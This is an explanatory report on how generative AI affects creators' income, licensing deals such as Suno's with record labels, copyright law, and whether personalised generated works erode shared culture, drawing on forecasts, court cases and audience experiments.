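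Production costs can fall suddenly. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, examined China's leading platform for commissioned art after someone leaked an advanced image model. The leak made anime-style pictures notably cheaper to produce than pictures in other styles. An anime illustrator's customers could hear about the leak and ask for a discount.

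A creator who sells finished works keeps at least some of the savings from using AI, while one who works for a studio may lose the job. PMP Strategy's *Study on the impact of Gen AI in Music & Audiovisual* (2024) forecasts large losses for screenwriters and for the writers who translate dialogue for dubbing and subtitles. In both cases producers would save money. When the consultancy did its interviews, automatic subtitles were already common in low-budget productions but rare in expensive ones. Goldberg and Lam's review of early research on AI and employment reports the clearest effects in writing and coding jobs that are easy to automate.

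Artists' earnings as a whole show less damage. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* compares American artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect only a little. It finds little sign that earnings fell in the more exposed occupations through 2023, and some estimates show a small rise. The evidence on employment is more mixed. One year is a short time for a new tool to spread, and the earnings figures for an occupation exclude people who have left it. If the lowest-paid illustrators quit, average earnings would rise even if nobody earned more.

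### What a model can't supply

The best hope for creators is that cheap generated works will increase demand for things that only people can provide. A listener with unlimited songs still can't generate the experience of seeing a band she loves in a crowded hall. If she spends less on recordings, she can spend more on tickets.

But people usually buy tickets to see musicians whose songs they know. If listeners spend more time on private songs, new musicians will find it harder to become known. Established stars would then benefit most from any extra demand for concerts, and a singer with a few hundred monthly listeners might gain nothing. Novelists and illustrators also have fewer ways to earn money in person. None of the studies of images and books above measured in-person earnings, so the idea is plausible but largely untested.

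Stock images that show a person need that person's signed permission, which is harder to arrange when an AI has generated the face. Goldberg and Lam found that the number of artists working without AI fell by about 20% in markets for pictures of people and 24% in other markets. The difference is a small piece of evidence that the requirement protected some photographers, though not many.

### The forecast that creators will lose over a fifth of their income

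The best-known forecast of creators' losses comes from a PMP Strategy study commissioned by CISAC, an international confederation of authors' and composers' societies. CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) estimates that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of audiovisual creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028. Limelight reports that the losses would total €22 billion over five years.

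For music, PMP Strategy first projected how much the collecting societies would pay creators in 2028 if generative AI didn't exist. It then estimated what percentage of each source of income AI would replace. In symbols, the loss is

loss = Σ Rᵢ × cᵢ

where Rᵢ is the projected income from source i and cᵢ is the share that AI takes. The consultancy set c at up to 30% for digital services and about 22% for television and radio. It also used 22% for live and background music, mainly because it expected shops and restaurants to play generated music. Altogether the loss comes to about €4 billion in 2028.

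The percentages came from interviews and workshops with people in the industry, including the collecting societies. These people know the business well, but they were estimating how customers would behave several years later, and the societies have an interest in showing that AI threatens their members. GEMA, a German collecting society, published a similar forecast by the consultancy Goldmedia, which put 27% of music authors' revenue at risk. The agreement between the two forecasts is weak support because collecting societies commissioned both.

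Many readers will take "losing 24%" to mean a pay cut. The study's figures for music streaming show why this is wrong.

| PMP Strategy's forecast for streaming | 2023 | 2025 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the market | €36bn | €43bn | €57bn |
| Share that AI music takes from human music | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Music creators' share of the market | 8.2% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Music creators' income from streaming | €3.0bn | €3.2bn | €3.6bn |

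The figures in the last row are the size of the market multiplied by the creators' share. "Creators" here means mainly songwriters and composers, because the study measures payments from collecting societies. It excludes performers' income from ticket sales.

Even in this gloomy forecast, songwriters' and composers' income from streaming rises by almost a quarter in five years. The loss is measured against the roughly €4.5 billion they would have received without AI. Record payments from collecting societies in 2026 or 2027 would therefore be consistent with the forecast. The growth rate is a better test, because the forecast implies that streaming payments to creators will grow by about 4% a year, compared with about 9% without AI. Growth near 9% would count strongly against the forecast, although changes in subscription prices could also affect the rate.

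PMP Strategy forecast that AI music would take about 5% of streaming revenue from human music in 2025. On Deezer, AI tracks made up only 1–3% of plays in April 2026, and most of those plays were probably fraudulent, so this part of the forecast looks much too high so far. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, whereas PMP Strategy expected some services to put them into "mood" playlists to save on royalties. If a service as large as Spotify did the same, AI's share could rise quickly without listeners asking for AI music.

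Personal generation has grown much faster. PMP Strategy put Suno's output at about 860,000 tracks a day in July 2024, and that output grew about eightfold in the next 14 months. The study projected that new AI-based music services would add about €1.4 billion to the streaming market in 2028. By February 2026, Suno alone was earning at an annual rate of $300 million.

PMP Strategy treated spending on AI music generators such as Suno as an addition to what people already spend on music. It rated songs that people make for their own entertainment as having "no direct impact" on creators' income, apart from reducing creators' share of a larger market. That is reasonable as long as people who pay for Suno keep their streaming subscriptions. If they begin to cancel those subscriptions, creators will lose money that the forecast didn't count, even if hardly anyone plays AI tracks on Deezer.

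## How creators are paid when their work trains the generator

If listeners move their spending from Spotify to Suno, musicians can still receive some of it, provided Suno pays them. Suno's songs clearly draw on theirs. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) quotes a court filing in which Suno acknowledged training on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. An AI company can pay for this training with a lump sum, a share of its revenue or a fee each time a user picks a particular artist. A government could also require it to pay a levy.

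### Four ways to pay

A lump sum buys permission for a period or settles a claim over past use, and it doesn't grow with the number of songs users make. Suno's yearly revenue rate rose sixfold between the start of 2025 and February 2026, so a musician who took a fixed fee at the start would not have shared in that growth. But a fixed fee paid upfront protects the musician if the service closes after a few months, as Sora did.

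A share of revenue suits private works better than a royalty per play. Suno's users seem to hear most of their songs only once or twice, so a royalty per play would pay creators very little. A share of subscription revenue would pay them even if users never replayed a song.

A service can pay artists per use when a user asks for a named artist's voice or style, or remixes a particular song, because it can record the choice. But users ask for artists they have heard of, so most of this money would probably go to stars. A session drummer whose playing helped the model learn what soul music sounds like would get none of it.

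Under a statutory levy, AI companies could train on any work without asking, but would have to pay a rate fixed by law. Dai and colleagues note that American copyright law already has similar schemes, including one for cable companies that retransmit broadcasts. The European Union has considered a statutory licence for AI training, according to *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*. A levy could pay independent creators whom AI companies would never bother to negotiate with, though those creators would lose the right to refuse.

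| Payment | What the amount depends on | Who usually receives it first |
|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | The bargain, or the number of works copied | The copyright owner, often a label or publisher |
| Share of revenue | What users pay the service | The copyright owner, who then divides it |
| Payment per use | How often users choose an artist or song | The artist's label and publisher, or the artist if she owns her rights |
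| Statutory levy | The legal rate | A collecting society, which divides it |

### What the companies have agreed

Warner, Universal and Sony sued Suno in June 2024. Warner settled in November 2025 for an undisclosed sum, according to SiliconANGLE's *Warner Music inks Suno deal amid cooling tensions over AI-generated music* (2025). Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones in 2026 and to restrict downloads. It also bought Songkick, a concert-listings service, from Warner.

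Suno released the replacements, a family of models called v6, on September 9, 2026. Its product chief, Jack Brody, said the company had trained them from scratch on music from its partners, including Warner, BMG and Believe, and on data about which songs users preferred. He said the training data included nothing from Universal or Sony. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026) reports that Suno has shared part of its revenue with its partners since launch day, but Suno hasn't said what percentage.

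Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony say Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. This could have happened through preference data, which came from users choosing between songs made by older models. Suno trained those models without the two labels' permission, so the users' choices may have carried something of the unlicensed music into v6, even if v6 never processed the recordings.

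Universal settled with Suno's rival Udio in October 2025. The settlement included compensation and licences for both recordings and compositions. The two companies planned a subscription service on which fans could rework songs by artists who agree to take part. Users can share the results with other subscribers but can't take them elsewhere. This "walled garden" keeps generated songs out of the royalty pool on services such as Spotify, so they don't dilute human musicians' share. A private listener loses little, since she can still play her song inside the service, but she can't send it to a friend who doesn't subscribe.

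Several companies are planning paid remixes. Spotify will charge Premium subscribers extra for its tool, and every Spotify user will be able to play the results, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal*. Universal also has a licensing deal with the audio company ElevenLabs for a remix service limited to artists who opt in. Suno plans something similar but has given no firm launch date, price or formula for paying artists, according to The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026).

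The picture library Shutterstock licenses its contributors' images to AI developers and, through a fund, pays contributors a percentage of the revenue in proportion to how many images each supplied. This is easy to calculate, but someone who uploads 1,000 nearly identical photographs of a tennis ball could earn 100 times as much as someone with 10 remarkable ones. If Shutterstock couldn't detect AI-generated images, contributors would also have an incentive to upload them in bulk.

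Under its lapsed agreement over Sora, Disney, the copyright owner, would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI, so the money would have gone to the AI company. Film studios usually own the characters their employees draw, so the deal could have gone ahead without paying the animators.

### What reaches the artists

Suno pays its partners, which decide how to divide the money. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that artists and songwriters "will share in revenue" from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Constantin (2026) is more sceptical, writing in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that labels get paid now, while artists must wait for a product that doesn't exist yet. Kyncl may keep his promise, but artists can't tell how much it is worth without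 a published rate or date.

The sums could be small. Suppose Suno paid its partners 20% of its $300 million in yearly revenue to license 10 million recordings. Divided equally, that would be $6 per recording. If a label passed on a quarter of that, an artist with 40 recordings would get $60 a year. These percentages are invented, but the example shows why the rule for dividing the money matters so much. Raising Suno's payment to 30% would give this artist only another $30.

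In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner for licensing its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the musicians. The union's contract requires the labels to pay musicians for a "new use" of a recording, and the union argues that AI training is one. Universal replies that the clause covers only uses for which another union agreement already sets a rate. Warner accuses the union of using the court to gain an advantage in contract talks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026). Both labels have asked the court to dismiss the case.

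Universal's artists will receive money from both its settlement with Udio and the new licences, according to Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). The money may reach Taylor Swift but not a violinist who played on someone else's record for a day's wage. Songwriters have a separate claim because a song and a recording of it have separate copyrights. Tiffany Red, who wrote "Replay" for the singer Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money what percentage she would get if an AI company had used the song.

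Artists also differ in how much say they have over the use of their work. Planet Money reports that Universal lets its artists opt in or out of AI training. Under Warner's agreement with Suno, artists control whether their names, voices and compositions appear in new AI music, but Brody says that Warner chose which recordings to hand over for training. A singer who can forbid imitations of her voice might therefore still have had her recordings used to train the model. Believe, which distributes music for many independent artists, says that those who agree to take part will be paid.

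### Measuring one work's contribution

When a user asks Suno for a slow soul song about her dog, the result draws on patterns from millions of recordings. With so many, retraining the model without nearly any one of them would make its songs almost no worse. Measured this way, nearly every recording contributes almost nothing, even though the model would be useless if all of them were removed.

A method called Data Shapley values a work by averaging what it adds to every possible combination of the other works. Suppose a generator is worth $6 if it learns from either of two similar ghost-story writers and $7 if it learns from both. Removing either writer lowers its value by only $1, and paying each writer $1 would distribute only $2 of the $7. Data Shapley instead averages the $6 a writer adds when she comes first and the $1 she adds when she comes second. Each writer gets $3.50, and the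 payments add up to the full $7.

Comparing two writers' contributions means training only a few versions of the model, but 30 works have more than a billion possible combinations, and each would need its own model. Researchers have found shortcuts, but *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* describes the method as practical only for dividing money among a few large suppliers. Warner and BMG could perhaps use it to settle their shares, but it wouldn't help Warner divide its share among thousands of musicians.

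Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how the finished model would change if one work had been given slightly more weight in training. This takes a lot of computing for a large model, and researchers disagree about whether the estimates are reliable. Both methods also need a definition of value. A conventional pop song may deserve more pay than an experimental one if value means revenue, but less if it means how much the model's range would shrink without the work.

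Paying artists whose work a generated song resembles would be easier, but two blues songs can be alike because both follow a century-old pattern. Suno has promised to add watermarks, which can help identify a song as Suno's but don't show whose music shaped it. In June 2026, Warner announced that it was buying Sureel AI, a start-up that tracks how AI systems use artists' work, according to Youbeat's *The Labels Struck the AI Deals* (2026). Even if Sureel's measurements are good, artists and labels would still have to agree on what to pay for.

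### Whether companies may train without permission

The law affects all these deals, because a company that can legally train on work for free has little reason to buy a licence. In the United States, the question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception to copyright. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it the company copied and the effect on the market for the original.

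Two rulings from 2025 show how uncertain the law is. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled that training on books was fair use if Anthropic had bought them, but not if it had downloaded them from pirate sites. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over the pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another judge accepted training on pirated books as fair use, but stressed that the authors might have won with better evidence. He was especially interested in whether AI works would flood the market, the kind of harm Chakrabarty and colleagues later looked for in sales of novels.

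Neither decision binds the Boston court hearing the labels' case against Suno. Suno admits taking training audio from YouTube, and argues fair use. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Universal and Sony have since brought a second suit over 60,202 more recordings. At the end of October, Suno asked the court to pause that suit until the court rules on fair use in the first, which covers 560 recordings.

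American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. The maximum for 60,202 recordings would be about $9 billion, more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June. A company facing that risk might pay for a licence even if it expected to win.

In the EU, a 2019 directive allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining" unless the owner has reserved that right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. AI companies have generally relied on this exception, but copyright owners dispute how far it covers generative models. The EU's AI Act requires companies to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training data.

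European law lets musicians refuse to have their work used for training, but they have to know about this right and use it. In July 2026 the German collecting society GEMA won a copyright case against Suno in a Munich regional court, but that decision doesn't settle the question for the rest of the EU.

### Why free use and strict copyright could both fail

Dai and colleagues argue that creators would do badly whether the courts allowed free training or required permission. In their model, creators earn money only by supplying work to AI companies, so they stop making an effort if the companies can take it for free. Real musicians also earn money from fans and concerts, so free training would weaken their incentives without removing them.

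Requiring permission fails for a different reason, which is that the AI company has too much bargaining power. Suppose each unit of a writer's effort adds $1 to the value of an AI, and h units cost her h²/2 dollars. Another unit costs her h, so the best outcome for everyone together is h = 1. If the company offers a price of p per unit, she works until h = p. Buying h units therefore costs the company h × h, and its profit is

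h − h²

This is highest when h is one half, so the company buys only half the effort that would be best. It could get more effort by offering a higher price, but it would have to pay that price for every unit.

That calculation describes an original writer, whose work doesn't overlap with anyone else's. When many writers follow the same conventions, their work overlaps, and each extra unit is worth less as they supply more. In the model, an extra unit is then worth k/h², where k is a constant. The best level of effort is where h = k/h², or h³ = k. An extra unit costs the company 2h, so it stops where 2h = k/h², or h³ = k/2. That makes h about 79% of the best level, compared with 50% for the original writer. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". It means that original writers' effort falls further below the best level, not that the company pays them a lower price.

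In the economic model, each work is an attempt at the best answer to a user's request, and convention is a source of error. That assumption suits medical questions better than love songs, since many listeners want a conventional chorus. The model also assumes a single buyer. If Suno, Udio and ElevenLabs competed for the same recordings, prices should rise and both problems should shrink.

The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all creators at once. Paying the original writer $1 per unit would bring her effort up to the best level but leave the AI company with no profit. The intermediary therefore combines the price per unit with a fixed deduction, which in this example could be 25 cents from the writer's $1, and lets the company keep it. The writer would gain 25 cents after the cost of her effort, and the company would also gain 25 cents. Without the intermediary, the company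 would gain the same amount, but the writer would gain only 12.5 cents.

Dai and colleagues assume that the intermediary knows how original each creator is and acts in creators' interests. Record labels already bargain for thousands of musicians, and the union's lawsuit shows how much it matters whether they act in musicians' interests. Prices would also be harder to set if training became the main use for new work, because there would be no ordinary sales to compare with. Fairly paid creators may still lose their audience, since Luo and colleagues found that compensation can increase displacement.

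### Paying a bonus for work that people want

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* avoids the attribution problem by rewarding new works instead of old ones. The platform pays the same bonus to every work that earns more than a certain amount. In the paper's model, these are the works that fill gaps in the catalogue.

Suppose a writer can spend $50 making a ghost comedy by hand and earn $100 from it, for a profit of $50. She could instead have an AI produce a work at no cost that earns $60 on average, so she uses the AI. If the platform then pays a $30 bonus for every work that earns at least $90, her profit from the handmade comedy rises to $80. If one AI work in ten reaches the threshold, using the AI earns her an average of $63, so she goes back to writing.

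An AI-made work that fills a gap also gets the bonus. As more people write ghost comedies, each one earns less, so the platform has to choose the threshold carefully. With some combinations of threshold and bonus, the model has no stable outcome.

On a real music service, a song often earns a lot because the singer is famous, not because its style is scarce. A bonus based on revenue would therefore go largely to people who would have recorded anyway. It may help keep new human work coming, but it wouldn't compensate musicians for work already used to train the generator, and those who have since retired would get nothing.

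### Who owns a work made from a prompt

American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, when it rejected a claim for a picture whose listed author was a machine. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. Users can own what they add, such as their own lyrics or substantial changes to a picture.

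EU law reaches a similar result. For copyright to apply, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect free and creative choices. A one-line request is unlikely to meet that standard. Someone who spends an evening choosing, cutting and rewriting has a stronger claim, but it is unclear how much of this work is enough.

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that paying subscribers own the music they generate. Under its terms, Suno transfers any rights it has in a song to the subscriber, but it doesn't promise that the song has a copyright. Suno's promise not to claim the song won't help the subscriber stop others from copying it if the song has no copyright.

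Most people who generate songs or stories for themselves have little reason to care whether copyright protects them. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying and selling a work, so that she can recover the cost of making it. If Joan generates a ghost story for herself, it has served its purpose once she has read it. She doesn't need to recover any costs from other readers, and a stranger who copied the story wouldn't make her copy any worse. If she wants to keep it secret, she needs privacy, which copyright isn't designed to provide.

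If she asks for a story about a famous character, the character's owner may still object to the service that made it, even if she never shows it to anyone. If she decides to publish the story, a rival could reprint the parts that the model wrote, so she would have good reason to rewrite them first.

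## Whether audiences would still have works in common

If Joan never shares her ghost story, none of her friends will have read it. She can tell them the plot, but they can't argue with her about the ending. How much she loses depends on how much of a story's pleasure comes from other people knowing it too.

### What other people add

The most obvious benefit of having works in common is conversation. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the game theorist Michael Chwe points out that someone might see *Titanic* just to be able to talk about it with friends and co-workers. Adler's explanation of stardom includes the same benefit.

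People who can't join a conversation about what others watched may feel worse, even if they watched something better. In *The Unforeseen Costs of Extraordinary Experience*, Gus Cooney, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson brought 68 people to a laboratory in groups of four. One member of each group watched a highly rated video of a street magician, while the other three watched a lower-rated animation. Everyone knew who was watching what. After the groups talked for five minutes, the people who had seen the magician felt worse than the others because they felt more excluded, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Share Our “Epic” Moments May Leave Us Feeling Left Out*. People who only imagined the situation expected those who saw the magician to feel better than the others.

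If people generally misjudge this, they could choose private works and regret it. But only 17 people in the experiment saw the magician, and each then joined three others who had all watched the same video. If each of the four had watched a private film, nobody would have been the odd one out, though they might have had less to say.

Chwe is mainly interested in what people know about each other's knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In his example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. Even if both hear the shout, they may stay on the bus because neither can tell whether the other heard. People can avoid this uncertainty when they refer to famous works. Joan can tell a new colleague that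 they're going to need a bigger boat and expect her to recognise the line from *Jaws*, but she would have to explain a line from a film she had generated.

Common knowledge may also affect whether a work changes what people do. CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University, describes a radio soap opera that seemed to have an effect only when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, and so knew that others had heard it too.

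Chwe looked for signs of this benefit in the price of television advertising, comparing 119 brands that advertised on the three big American networks during three months of 1988 and 1989. Some were "social" goods, such as beer and computers, which people want more when others buy them. Their makers favoured popular shows, where each viewer knows that many others are watching. They also paid about 20% more per thousand households than other advertisers, after adjusting for factors such as viewers' age, sex and income. But 13 of the 18 social brands were beers, so the result may be mostly about beer. It also measures what advertisers believed, which may differ from what viewers enjoyed.

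### A better fit against more company

It is hard to measure how much an audience attracts further viewers, because good films draw big audiences anyway. In *Something to Talk About*, Gilchrist and Sands (2016) used unexpected weather to separate the two effects for 1,381 films released widely in American cinemas between 2002 and 2012. When the weather brought 100 extra people to a film's opening weekend, almost 50 more came the next weekend and almost 30 the weekend after that. Over five weekends, the 100 extra viewers brought in at least 100 others.

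Gilchrist and Sands conclude that these later viewers came partly because they wanted to share the experience. If they had come because friends told them the film was good, a bigger opening should have helped good films more than bad ones. Gilchrist and Sands found no such difference when they used critics' reviews to measure quality, although they don't rule out some role for recommendations. Most of the effect occurred within the same metropolitan area, which suggests that it came from conversations between friends rather than national publicity. The effect was nearly 50% stronger for films suitable for children.

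Gilchrist and Sands represent this preference by adding a term to the value of a film that rises with the number of people who have already seen it. The same term can extend the earlier comparison between a human work and a generated one. Suppose Joan already subscribes to services that offer both, so that price doesn't affect tonight's choice:

Shared work: q_S − d + λn

Generated work: q_G − κ

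Here q_S and q_G are the quality of the two works, d is the taste mismatch and κ is prompting effort. The new term is λn, where n is the number of Joan's acquaintances who know the shared work and λ is what each of them adds to its value. She prefers the shared work if

λn > d − κ + (q_G − q_S)

Suppose a shared series and one generated for Joan both have a quality of 0.7, and prompting takes no effort. The generated series suits her perfectly. The shared one loses 0.3 because it doesn't match her taste as well, but gains 0.02 for each person she knows who is watching it. Joan will choose the shared series if more than 15 people she knows are watching it. With 20, it is worth 0.8 to her, against 0.7 for the generated series. If the generator's quality improves to 0.8, she will choose the shared series only if more than 20 people she knows are watching it.

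Joan's choice also affects her friends. If only 14 of them follow the shared series, it is worth 0.68 to her, and she gains 0.02 by switching to a private one. But each of the 14 then has one fewer person to talk to and loses 0.02, for a total loss of 0.28. Some of them may then switch too. People could therefore abandon a series one by one, each for a sensible reason, and end up worse off than if they had all kept watching.

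If this effect also works in reverse, Gilchrist and Sands's results roughly suggest that a film that loses 100 viewers to private entertainment on its opening weekend could lose about 200 in all. However, the extra viewers in their study came mostly from other films, so the people a film lost might still go to the cinema.

Sharing a series with other people can't always make up for a poor fit with one's taste. Most people discuss what they watch with only a few others. If Joan gains nothing from having more than ten acquaintances who know a series, sharing it adds at most 0.2 to its value. She would then prefer a private series whenever the shared one's mismatch is greater than 0.2, even if the whole country is watching the shared one. For music that helps her fall asleep, λ is probably close to zero.

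The pleasure of sharing art with friends protects hits much more than it protects a band with a few thousand scattered fans. If none of a listener's friends know the band, generated music only has to suit the listener's taste better for the listener to prefer it. The band still has an advantage if its fans find each other online or at concerts.

### Eight charts from the same 48 songs

Other people's choices also help people decide what to try. Nobody has read a newly generated story, so it comes without this help. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, the best-known experiment on how people use such information.

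The researchers built a website where 14,341 people, most of them from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided everyone else among eight separate "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the songs started with zero downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in a random order. In the second, the worlds listed them from most to least popular, which made the download counts harder to ignore.

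In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no download counts. Popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the effect was stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The hits also became harder to predict. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. One song came first in one world and fortieth in another, according to the Cornell Alumni Magazine.

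The download counts changed which songs people chose much more than how many they chose. People downloaded an average of 1.2 songs each with the counts and 1.1 without them in the first run, and 1.4 with the counts and 1.5 without them in the second. Participants couldn't discuss the songs on the site, so the experiment mostly left out the pleasure of sharing them. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have critics, marketing and media attention.

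*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 people in which researchers reversed the popularity rankings. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

People benefit from having some songs in common, but it often doesn't matter much which ones. Each of the eight worlds produced its own hits, and a few hundred people were enough to produce them. If society broke up into Clark's islands, each island could still have its own culture, provided its inhabitants could see what the others there liked. Someone who listened only to songs made for them would have no songs in common with anyone else.

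### What better recommendations did on Netflix

Recommender systems already tailor which works they suggest to each person, so they offer some evidence about how personalisation affects audiences. The largest recent test, reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), covered 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender system Netflix had at the start, while the other received every improvement its engineers released.

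With the better system, recommendations and viewing shifted from the most-played 5% of titles to the next 45%, and hardly changed for the bottom half.

| Outcome | Effect of the improved system |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played per subscriber | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

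To measure concentration, Aridor and colleagues squared each title's share of the total and added up the results:

concentration = Σ s²

This is also the probability that two plays picked at random are of the same title. If it was 1 in 100 before, a fall of 1.2% would make it 0.988 in 100, which viewers would hardly notice. If the same fall happened every 60 days for ten years, though, the probability would drop by about half. Nobody knows whether it would continue for that long.

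People could still have as many titles in common as before, because they also watched more titles. Suppose two subscribers each watch 100 titles, and any title one picks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given title the other picks. On average they have 100 × 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10, titles in common. If each watches 1.2% more titles and the chance of a match falls by 1.2%, they have about 10.1. The calculation is rough, partly because Netflix's measure counts every episode of a series, but it shows that friends can still have as much to talk about when viewing is less concentrated.

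Aridor and colleagues attribute the shift to the middle tail to how much data each title generates. When a system can't predict what someone would like, it tends to suggest something popular. A better system needs fewer past viewings to predict who would enjoy a moderately popular series, so it suggests the latest hit less often. The most obscure titles have too few viewers for even the better system to make good predictions about them. The researchers all worked for Netflix, but they found that improvements in its technology raised viewing by less than 1%, a result that does little to promote the company.

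### Podcasts for people who had never tried them

An earlier experiment on Spotify, reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020), found a larger effect. It included 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, their home screens offered ten "Podcasts to Try". Some users saw podcasts that a model had picked based on their musical tastes, while the others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their own sex, age group and country.

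Personalised suggestions increased the number of podcasts people played by 28.90%. Among those who played at least one, a measure of how widely each person listened across categories, such as comedy and true crime, was 11.51% lower. Differences between people in what they listened to rose by 5.96%.

Differences between people were almost certain to increase somewhat, because the comparison group saw the same lists of popular podcasts as others like them. Holtz and colleagues also compared categories rather than individual shows. Two fans of true crime may never have heard the same episode, so the results don't show how many podcasts people had in common. When people found podcasts elsewhere in the app, the differences between them didn't measurably increase.

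Recommendations can also bring people together. Holtz and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which a recommender system reduced variety across all users without reducing it for individuals. They give the example of four people who each listen to a different item, A, B, C or D. If a recommender persuades all four to listen to A and B, each person hears more variety, and they all have two items in common to talk about.

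### Why generation could go further

Recommenders can only spread people across works that exist. If the 8.6 million subscribers in the Netflix experiment had scattered evenly over a catalogue of 5,000 titles and watched one each, every title would have had about 1,700 viewers. A fan might not know any of the other viewers but could find them online. Studios have to recover their fixed costs, so they have good reason not to make a series for 1,700 people.

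A personalised generated work needs only one viewer to be worth making. The minimum audience for a catalogue title no longer applies, unless the service stores and reuses its results, as Kuaishou does. Netflix's recommendations for obscure titles are limited because its recommender predicts who would like a work mainly from data on people who have already watched it. A generator doesn't need earlier viewers, because it can make a work from data about the user.

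Several writers expect art made on demand for one person to isolate people. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that it individualises people more radically than social media, whose users at least share a platform. *Filter Babel* (2026) describes a "crowd of one" and a woman whose evenings are full of content, though "none of it can become common ground with anyone at the table". *AI as Entertainment* (2026) suggests that people may have fewer stories in common. The mechanism is plausible, but these papers don't measure how often it happens.

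Joan, the woman in *Filter Babel*, could send her friends what she has made. If she and 20 friends each shared one three-minute song a week, each of them could hear the other 20 in an hour, and every song would have an audience of 21. A group that size could have its own private jokes and favourite choruses. But it would be hard to get people to listen to their friends' songs when they could be making their own.

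### Personal episodes in a shared world

Many personalised works will probably use characters and settings that people already know, as Polska imagines. Joan and a colleague might watch different episodes about the same detective and still compare what happened to her in each.

Suppose this keeps half of the benefit of sharing. With the earlier numbers, a personal episode that fits Joan perfectly is worth 0.7 + 0.01n, while the common version is worth 0.4 + 0.02n. Joan would stay with the common version only if more than 30 acquaintances watched it, compared with 15 when the alternative was a private series. Personal episodes would give her more to talk about than private works do, but they could also draw people away from common versions they would have chosen over private works.

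No one seems to have measured how much of the benefit of a shared series remains when viewers get personal versions. Researchers could give half of a group of friends the same episode of a new series and the other half personal versions, then compare how long they talk about it. The answer may depend on what varies between versions. Friends can probably enjoy arguing about two different endings, but if the detective is a murderer in one version and the victim in another, they may hardly be discussing the same story. Polska worries that companies could claim ownership of elements such as gestures and personality traits, leaving people less free to build on them.

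Remixes of known songs, such as those that Spotify and Universal plan to offer, leave audiences with more in common than private songs do. But a song has to become a hit before many people will know it well enough to remix it. If private songs took up most of the time people now spend on new music, there might be so few new hits that people would still be remixing those of 2026 twenty years later.

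### Live events

Live events are the best evidence that people still want to watch the same thing at the same time. The Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, drew a record 94 million viewers in 1996, and every game since 2008 has drawn more, according to Fortune (2026). Dubach reports in *Economics of a Super Bowl Ad* that the 2026 game had 124.9 million viewers. That is a third more than in 1996, so the audience has grown a little faster than the American population. Chwe told Postrel that the game is a "common-knowledge generator", because everyone watches it and knows that everyone else does.

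A model could generate a football match for one viewer in which their team wins in the last minute, but millions of people wouldn't be waiting for the result, and nobody at work would care about it the next day. For the same reason, real matches, elections, award shows and singing contest finals should be among the last events to lose their audiences to personalised works.

Live sport can't replace everything else that people watch together. The Super Bowl takes place once a year, and someone who dislikes American football gets little from it. Football games made up 84 of the 100 most-watched US broadcasts of 2025, according to Dubach. Few dramas and comedies can still attract audiences of that size.

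### Whether mass culture had already broken up

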